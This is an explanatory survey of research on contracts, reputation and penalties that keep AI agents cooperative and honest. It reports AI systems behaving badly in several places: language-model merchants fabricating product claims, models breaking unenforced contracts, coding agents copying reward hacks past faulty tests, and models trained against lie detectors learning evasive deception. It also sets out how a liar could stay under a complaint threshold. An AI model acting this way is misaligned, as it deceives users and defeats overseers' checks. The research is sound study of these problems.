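The 2017 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had a Diplomacy league in which agents could not break their promises. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes one of the entries. Competitors wrote only the negotiating part of their agents. Every entry used the same tactical program, which chose the orders and always obeyed the deals. Agents could promise a particular order or agree to stay out of a province, including for later years of the game.

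When agreements are enforced, a negotiator has less need to judge whether its partners are trustworthy. An earlier Diplomacy agent, Diplominator, expected other players to return its help. It estimated from their past behaviour how likely they were to do so, and stopped helping those that had not. Tan's agent mainly considered whether a deal suited its own plans. When another player asked for support, half of the acceptance score depended on whether the agent needed the unit for itself. It still kept track of who had supported or attacked it, since players could attack wherever no deal prevented them.

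An unbreakable contract may hold an agent to a deal that has become bad for it. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, note that writing every possible future event into a contract is often impractical. They propose a levelled commitment contract, which lets either side withdraw by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance.

Suppose a seller expects to make 3 points from a job and the buyer expects to gain 4. The seller can withdraw by paying the buyer a penalty of 5. It then gets an offer of another job that would earn it 12. If it withdraws to take that job, it keeps 7 instead of 3, and the buyer gets 5 instead of 4. Both are better off than if the contract had forced the seller to do the original job.

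When a contract lets either side withdraw by paying a penalty, agents may withdraw less often than they should. If both want to leave, each has reason to wait for the other to withdraw first, because the one that waits collects the penalty and is also freed from the contract. *Leveled-Commitment Contracting* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2002) shows that these contracts can still raise both sides' expected payoffs, and can make possible some deals that neither side would accept under full commitment.

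An agent that accepts a penalty to leave an agreement has not broken its word, because the agreement allowed this. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter defection. If the penalty for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma were only 0.5 points, a lone defector would still earn 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

### Why a selfish proposer chooses an efficient contract

In Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the agent that cleans gets no reward for it, so no selfish agent would accept a contract that only required it to clean. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) lets the other agents give some of their reward to the one that cleans. One agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward the agents will transfer to one another, depending on the state of the game and what they do. The contract takes effect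 only if everyone accepts it. The agents can then act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward the game allows. This guarantee is stronger than the folk theorem's, which shows that good equilibria exist but doesn't rule out bad ones.

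"Sufficiently rich" means the proposer can attach any transfer up to *R*/(1 − γ) to every combination of state and actions, where *R* is the largest reward an agent can receive in one step and γ is the discount factor. This limit is also the most an agent could earn in the whole game, so fines can be large enough to deter any deviation. If *R* is 3 and γ is 0.8, the limit is 15 points.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the proposer wants an efficient result. Without a contract, Red and Green earn 1 each. If both cooperate, they earn 4 in total. Green will accept a contract only if it earns at least 1, so Red can keep at most 3. Red therefore proposes a large fine for defection and a payment of 1 point from Green on signing. Both then cooperate, and Red ends up with 3 and Green with 1. Any contract that produced a smaller total would leave less for Red.

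In equilibrium, Green accepts this contract even though it gains nothing from it. If Green refused, Red would want to improve the offer by the smallest possible amount, but there is no smallest amount, so Red would have no best offer.

The result is efficient but can be very unfair, since the proposer takes the whole gain. Letting several agents make proposals does not easily solve this. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the total may then fall short of the maximum, because an agent can gain by improving its bargaining position before another makes an offer. They suggest limiting the size of transfers where fairness matters, though this may reduce the total.

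The theorem also assumes that every agent can see the full state of the game and that the contract can identify who deviated. If the next state always reveals who deviated, the contract does not need to refer to the agents' actions.

### Learning what a contract is worth

Agents that learn by trial and error may reject a good contract before they know how to use it. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* reports this problem for contracts that penalise a breach. Early in training, agents act at random, so they break the contracts they sign, are penalised and learn not to sign. Hughes and colleagues had to force the agents to sign occasionally until they could keep their contracts.

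Christoffersen and colleagues address a similar problem with a training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). For the first 90% of training, the program imposes contracts at random and the agents learn to play under each. It then freezes how they play, and the agents learn only which contracts to propose and accept. By then they have a reasonable estimate of what each contract would earn them.

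The researchers tested MOCA with two, four and eight agents in five games. In one of them, Emergency Merge, cars approach a junction with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay and a car loses only 1, so the ambulance can give the cars points to make way and still be better off.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation in groups of every size. In Emergency Merge, Cleanup and Harvest, MOCA's total reward nearly always matched or exceeded that of a single controller trained to maximise the group's reward. The controller can do worse because it has to choose every agent's action at once, which becomes very hard to learn in larger groups. The exception was Harvest with two agents. Agents in this game must avoid picking apples too fast, but with only two there was so much room that selfish agents without contracts did best.

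Ordinary reinforcement learning also worked well with contracts in the simpler games. It did better than MOCA in the public goods game but worse in the larger versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Letting agents give rewards away without a contract helped much less. An agent can promise a gift and then keep the reward, so gifts do not solve the original problem.

However, the designers did much of the agents' work for them. In Cleanup, they fixed the form of the contract in advance, so the agents only had to agree on a price between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. That is much easier than working out what the contract should cover.

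### Comparing contracts with retaliation and reputation

Language models can write contracts themselves and play under other arrangements without retraining, so Tewolde and colleagues could compare several remedies using the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

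There were three games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers choose prices from $2 to $5. Both earn the lower price, but the seller who chose it gains 2 points and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.

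Under repetition, models kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The researchers ran 15 rounds and weighted the scores as if each round had an 80% chance of leading to another.

Contracts and mediators were available in games played only once. Each model proposed a contract, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winning contract. They chose a mediator in the same way, and each decided whether to delegate to it.

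Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, contracts, mediators and the fuller form of reputation can each support cooperation in equilibrium, for any outcome that every agent prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof uses strategies similar to grim trigger. For example, with contracts, all agents propose and approve the same good contract, and return to the original equilibrium if it is not adopted.

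This theorem, unlike the one in *Get It in Writing*, doesn't rule out universal defection. It also gives no reason to expect one remedy to do better than another, yet the remedies' results differed greatly.

The table shows all four games on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for individual games are average payoffs converted to that scale.

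| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simpler reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

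Contracts did best overall, but most of their lead over repetition came from two games. The difference was small in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better in the trust game. Contracts had the largest advantage in the public goods game, probably because a contract can fine a player who cheats without hurting the third player. Several models also defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma even when they would play with the same partners again, which made cooperation harder to establish.

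The poor results for reputation may be due more to the models than to reputation itself. Knowing how a partner's earlier partners behaved should help an agent tell a punisher from a cheat, but the models did worse with this information. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when models saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, although this should have made cheating more tempting.

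Contracts were easier for most models to use than punishment, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The models usually accepted the winning contract, and deciding whether to cooperate was then easy.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Weaker models sometimes had trouble with contracts too. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is already the best response to a cooperative partner, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did poorly with contracts even though every other remedy solved the problem for them.

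### What happens when people switch to the most successful models

People may stop using models that earn little, so Tewolde and colleagues also simulated how the mix of models would change, using a method from evolutionary game theory called replicator dynamics. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. At every step, models that earn more than average against the current population gain share, and those that earn less lose it.

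Whether this helps cooperation depends on who earns more. The example below uses the prisoner's dilemma with a population split equally between two types of agent. Cooperators in the repeated game use grim trigger, and the figures for that game are expected totals at δ = 0.8.

| Game | Cooperator's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| Played once, no contract | 1 | 2 |
| Played once, lone defector pays 1.5 points | 1.75 | 1.25 |
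| Repeated | 7 | 6 |

Without the contract or repeated play, defectors earn more and take over. With either, cooperators can earn more and spread, so they increasingly meet one another. While the contract is in force, it gives cooperators an advantage however few there are. In the repeated game, they need to make up more than a quarter of the population, because otherwise they lose too much in their first encounters with defectors.

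The six models followed this pattern. Over 1,000 steps, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a remedy, but rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 with mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 with contracts. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation because partners changed every round, which left no fixed match-ups to compare.

After selection, repetition worked almost as well as contracts, so the original gap between them was largely due to models that played badly. GPT-4o, for example, had the lowest average payoff under repetition, mediation and contracts. But selection could only change the mix of these six models, and a developer might train a new agent specifically to find weaknesses in the contracts that others propose.

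### Contracts with gaps

Real contracts are usually more complex than a fine for defecting. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models cross a board of coloured squares. Each player had to give up a chip of the right colour to enter a square, and on some boards each needed two chips from the other to reach the goal. Players could promise to supply chips for a partner's later moves, but without a contract they could refuse when the time came. Across six models, players failed to honour 32% of these promises, though some may have run out of chips.

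The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another language model turned their agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a language model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. When the players depended on each other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts.

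An enforced contract could be worse than none. Both types of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average too few for both players to finish. Players with code contracts usually went on to arrange the rest. Those with ordinary-language contracts accepted only half as many further deals, often refusing because they believed the contract already covered what they needed.

On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Contracts that transferred points were often one-sided, with only one player due to receive anything from the other on 39% of these boards.

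Current models still need enforcement if they are told only to maximise profit. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on unenforced catering contracts. Their partners were programs that complied for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest when GPT-5.6 Sol was the customer, and it usually withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived. It gained an average of 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that complied. Holding the payment in escrow would have prevented this.

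Telling the models not to cheat first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 3% and 13% of games. The prospect of future dealings can therefore prevent many of the breaches that a binding contract would, though it also reduced the models' profits.

When two models negotiated with each other, about 15% of the contracts they agreed to left at least one side worse off, on average, than no deal. Enforcement would have held the agents to those contracts, which is the problem that levelled commitment is meant to solve.

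### A binding promise and a false statement

Contracts also need an enforcer. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lists several possibilities, including courts, smart contracts (code that executes when set conditions are met), and programs that agents submit to act on their behalf. Each requires a way to check what happened. A smart contract can easily confirm that a payment arrived, but it needs outside evidence to determine whether a report was accurate or a meal was edible, and the agents must trust whoever supplies it.

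Even perfect enforcement only holds agents to the terms they agreed on, so an agent can still lie during negotiation to get better terms. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who would trade ten oranges for one apple but pretends to want the apple less, so as to give up only five. In the prisoner's dilemma contract described earlier, Red offers Green just enough to make it accept. If Green would earn 1 point without a contract but convinces Red that it would earn 1.8, Red will offer it 1.8. As long as Green then keeps the contract, enforcement protects what it gained by lying.

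Tewolde and colleagues' results do not show whether contracts reduce such lies, because the study measured cooperation and all payoffs were public, so the models had no private information to lie about.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose checking negotiations as they happen. Their program sits between agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced, and blocks messages that break the negotiation's rules. In an auction, for example, each bidder must send a coded fingerprint of its bid before revealing the bid, so that the bidder cannot change the amount later. This commits the bidder to an amount but does not show that the amount is what the item is worth to the bidder.

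The auction is instead meant to make honest bidding the best strategy. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small, older Llama models in 30 auctions each. With one model, the winner bid its exact value every time. With the other, the winner did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item it valued at 90. These inaccurate bids were probably mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, since they could not have earned the bidder anything. The item went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions, so an observer could not have told from the results alone which model was bidding truthfully.

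## What happens when lies are hard to detect or cost nothing?

A program can hold a buyer's money until a jacket arrives, but it can't check the seller's claim that the jacket is waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace with this problem. Language models act as merchants and write the product listings. The platform is never told which claims are true and receives only buyers' complaints, which are unreliable because some misled buyers stay silent and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A false product claim breaks no agreement, so the experiment tests whether punishment makes agents truthful, not whether it makes them keep promises.

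### Telling merchants to be honest

The researchers built their markets from real product catalogues. They showed each merchant its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes. Any attribute the merchant added counted as fabricated if the full catalogue record did not support it, so a correct guess counted as true.

Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the merchants. They were told to list only genuine attributes but were also put under pressure to beat their competitors, and they had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%. The pressure came from instructions that partly contradicted the request for honesty. One version told merchants that their only objective was to be more attractive than their rivals, and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers. The result therefore shows which instruction these models tended to follow when two conflicted.

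Rewording the request as a strict rule, an ethical appeal or a checklist did not reliably help. Only a warning about complaints and penalties made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates fell to 48% and 43%. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resolve the conflict differently.

Fabrication also won sales. When language models acted as buyers and had no way to check the listings, they chose a listing with a single invented feature over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

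### A penalty based on complaints

The simplest penalty lowers a merchant's rating in proportion to its complaint rate, *D*. It has two faults. Honest merchants lose part of their rating to mistaken complaints, and making the penalty three times as severe triples that loss. Trusted merchants also get off lightly, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise them less and so complain less often when misled. Their own penalty, called CARP, is

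*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

where *r* is the merchant's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, shown to the merchant as zero to five stars, and *c* sets the overall severity. Complaint rates up to τ cost nothing. Above that, each further complaint costs more when the merchant's rating is high.

In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Adding a margin of half that amount gives τ = 0.075. A real platform could estimate the 5% from the merchants with the fewest complaints, if enough merchants are honest. The value λ = 3.6 comes from assuming that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no stars as about one with five. A platform could not learn this ratio from complaints alone, because it never knows which buyers were misled.

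Suppose 92% of misled buyers complain when the merchant has no stars, and 20% complain when the merchant has five. The two dishonest merchants below each mislead half their buyers.

| Merchant | Complaint rate | Proportional penalty | CARP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, five stars | 5% | 0.05*c* | 0 |
| Dishonest, no stars | 48.5% | 0.485*c* | 0.41*c* |
| Dishonest, five stars | 12.5% | 0.125*c* | 0.23*c* |

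The dishonest five-star merchant has a complaint rate of 12.5%, with 10 points from misled buyers and 2.5 from satisfied ones. This is 5 points above τ, and multiplying the excess by 1 + 3.6 gives a penalty of 0.23*c*. This merchant pays about a quarter as much as the dishonest merchant with no stars under the proportional penalty, and more than half as much under CARP.

A high rating keeps some of its advantage in this example, although Yang and colleagues describe the multiplier as removing it. The multiplier makes up for the missing complaints but not for the fixed allowance, which cancels most of a 12.5% complaint rate and only a small part of a 48.5% one. Such an allowance also protects honest merchants only if they have enough customers. With 20 buyers, an honest merchant has a 26% chance of at least two mistaken complaints, which would put it over the limit. With 200 buyers, the chance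 of exceeding the limit is about 4%.

### What happened to buyers and honest merchants

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalties and with no penalty, in markets of 30 merchants that lasted five rounds. They scored each option by adding the share of buyers misled by fabrication to the share of sales that honest merchants lost to mistaken complaints. CARP had the lowest score with all four models, and closed most of the gap between a market with no penalty and one where the platform knows the truth.

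| Penalty | Sales kept by honest merchants |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Proportional, with *c* = 3 | 91% |
| Recent complaints count for more | 96% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| Penalty once excess complaints add up to a set total | 96% |
| CARP without the allowance | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

The protection of honest merchants therefore comes from the allowance. Buyers benefit because a merchant that loses its rating sells less and may also fabricate less. The drop in sales helps buyers even if the merchant becomes no more honest, just as punishment in Diplomacy could make a cheat lose without changing how it played.

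### Did the penalty make merchants more honest?

To separate these effects, the study ran 30 merchants for six rounds under four conditions. In two of them, lying carried no penalty because a merchant kept a high rating whatever it claimed.

| Condition | Penalty | Added message |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | None | Placebo |
| C | CARP | Placebo |
| D | CARP | Reflection note |

A program added the reflection note, called SPARC, only after a merchant's rating had fallen. The note told the merchant that its rating and sales had dropped, that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and that it should reverse the change. The note did not mention honesty. The placebo was about as long and appeared in the same rounds, but asked the merchant to review the organisation and wording of its listings.

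The placebo changed fabrication by no more than 4 percentage points, and adding the penalty to the placebo made almost no difference. Merchants in condition C kept making things up even though they could see their ratings fall and their instructions said that sales depended on ratings. Fabrication fell sharply with the reflection note. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, the rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower in D than in B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones.

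Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, since they fabricated when lying had no penalty and held back when it lost them sales. But the reflection note, unlike the placebo, also told merchants what to do. A merchant that simply obeyed the note would remove its latest additions without considering lost sales. It would presumably do the same if those additions were true and its rating had dropped by chance. A fairer comparison would report the drop without telling the merchant how to respond, or send the same note after a truthful change.

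The merchants' written reasoning does not settle the matter. With the penalty and the note, the merchants blamed a fall in rating or sales on a claim they had added in 62% to 80% of their explanations, but they had just been told in the note to draw roughly this conclusion. In another test, the instructions in every round included an explanation that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales. The merchants then gave the same reasoning in 27% to 69% of explanations, but fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the note. So these models could describe the incentive without acting on it.

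When the note appeared only after a ratings drop, merchants began fabricating again once their ratings recovered, and the cycle repeated. The version with memory prevented this and held fabrication at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma, but it did so by continuing to tell merchants not to bring back the old change after their ratings recovered. To find out whether merchants had acquired a lasting habit of honesty, researchers would have to remove both the penalty and the note and let them keep selling.

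### Lying within the allowance

A merchant that knows about the allowance can try to lie just little enough to avoid the penalty. If misled buyers complain with probability *p* and satisfied ones with probability *e*, it reaches the limit when the share of buyers it misleads is

(τ − *e*)/(*p* − *e*)

In the earlier example, the merchant with no stars could mislead about 3% of its buyers without penalty, and the merchant with five stars could mislead 17%. The higher multiplier for trusted merchants doesn't help here, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

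Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfect liar of this kind would mislead 2.3% of buyers under their standard settings, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The language models overshot the limit when told to stay just below it, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%. They lost their ratings but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. Their failure is weak evidence of security, because a merchant with more than a few rounds could learn where the limit lies.

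### What buyers learn after the sale

Punishment is easier when buyers discover the truth by using the product. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers running on GPT-4o could earn $4 on a good product or $6 by passing off a poor one as good. When only ratings restrained them, every seller's answers to questions posed before it acted included a plan to exploit the final rounds, which is another case of the last-round problem.

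The researchers then let sellers stake $8 on a claim. A buyer that found the claim false could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share *q* of false claims, lying earns 6 − 8*q* on average, so honesty pays at least as well once they challenge one in four. A successful challenger also gains $7, which gives it an incentive to act, unlike an agent that punishes at its own expense.

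Average sales of misrepresented goods fell from 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Each average comes from five runs, and results varied a good deal between runs. In a separate test where messages warned sellers of a price war, stakes barely reduced sales of misrepresented goods, from 9.8 under ratings alone to 8.0.

With some services, customers can't tell whether the provider was honest even after the work is done. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents sold repairs to customers that did not know whether their problem was big or small. A provider could do too little, do too much, or charge for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one. Customers could detect only the first of these, because it left their problem unsolved.

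Letting customers recognise their previous providers had small, inconsistent effects on honesty over 16 rounds. It often slightly reduced under-treatment and overcharging but increased unnecessary treatment. Customers mostly chose by price and did not consider what a provider stood to gain by cheating them. In one-shot markets, a rule requiring providers to solve the customer's problem guaranteed adequate treatment. Providers instructed to care about efficiency rarely cheated, so for these agents the goal in their instructions mattered more than whether customers could recognise them.

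### Training against an imperfect lie detector

Yang and colleagues changed what their merchants read without changing the models. Training that rewards only results can make a model itself more deceptive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win simulated sales and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

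A developer might try to prevent this by penalising lies during training, but it needs a way to detect them. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a detector on answers already labelled truthful or deceptive. The detector reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. They then used the detector's classifications to help decide which answers a model should learn to prefer.

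The model's instructions contained the answers to the test questions. In one question, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The instructions say that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a deceptive answer denies any incident. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. The score of 2 represents a hurried reviewer who prefers a pleasing lie to an awkward truth.

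With one training method, most answers were deceptive even when the detector caught more than half of the lies in the original data. Some wordings get past the detector more often than others, and a model that tries many of them can learn which ones work. The share of lies caught, *q*, can therefore fall during training. If *q* were fixed, lying would earn 2 − 3*q* on average, and honesty would be better whenever *q* exceeded one-third.

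The following results come from three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model tries eight answers to each question, so it can discover evasive lies that were not in the data. Its deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without this exploration. With DPO, the deception rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

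The third influence was a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which in this case was mostly honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty kept GRPO models honest, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

In general, training produced honesty when the detector caught nearly all lies, when the model had little opportunity to experiment, or when training kept it close to an honest starting point. It produced evasion when the detector missed many lies and the model could experiment enough to find them. The detector still rated many of these lies as more suspicious than true answers. A stricter threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check for lies that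 the model has learned to get past the first one.

A follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), found that larger models evaded detection less often. When Llama models were trained with a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest size.

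False alarms were the main practical problem. When trained on data that matched the task, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detectors trained on other data flagged 3.7% to 14% of Llama's honest answers and 43% to 67% of Qwen's. A company whose agents negotiate contracts would therefore need examples of lies told in negotiations, which may be hard to collect and label.

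Using this kind of detector requires access to the model's internals, which an agent's developer has but a trading partner usually doesn't. The detector also wouldn't catch a sincere promise that the agent later breaks.

### Cheating spreads even after a rejection

Catching one agent may do little to restrain the others if they learn from what it did. The best evidence concerns agents that cheat on programming tasks, which involve no negotiating partner and no promise. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task.

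When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

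This does not mean that the agents were indifferent to punishment, because the only penalty they risked by copying was rejection. Vaid points out that agents could also learn how to cheat from the shared record. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, while even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed it. Breaking a promise rarely takes such know-how, so rejected breaches might spread less easily in a negotiation. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

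Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but only if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat if nobody had labelled it yet, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but in the networks no agents cheated on the second problem.

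Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating could bias a system towards assigning tasks to the agents that cheated. A reputation based on test results would then reward cheating instead of discouraging it.
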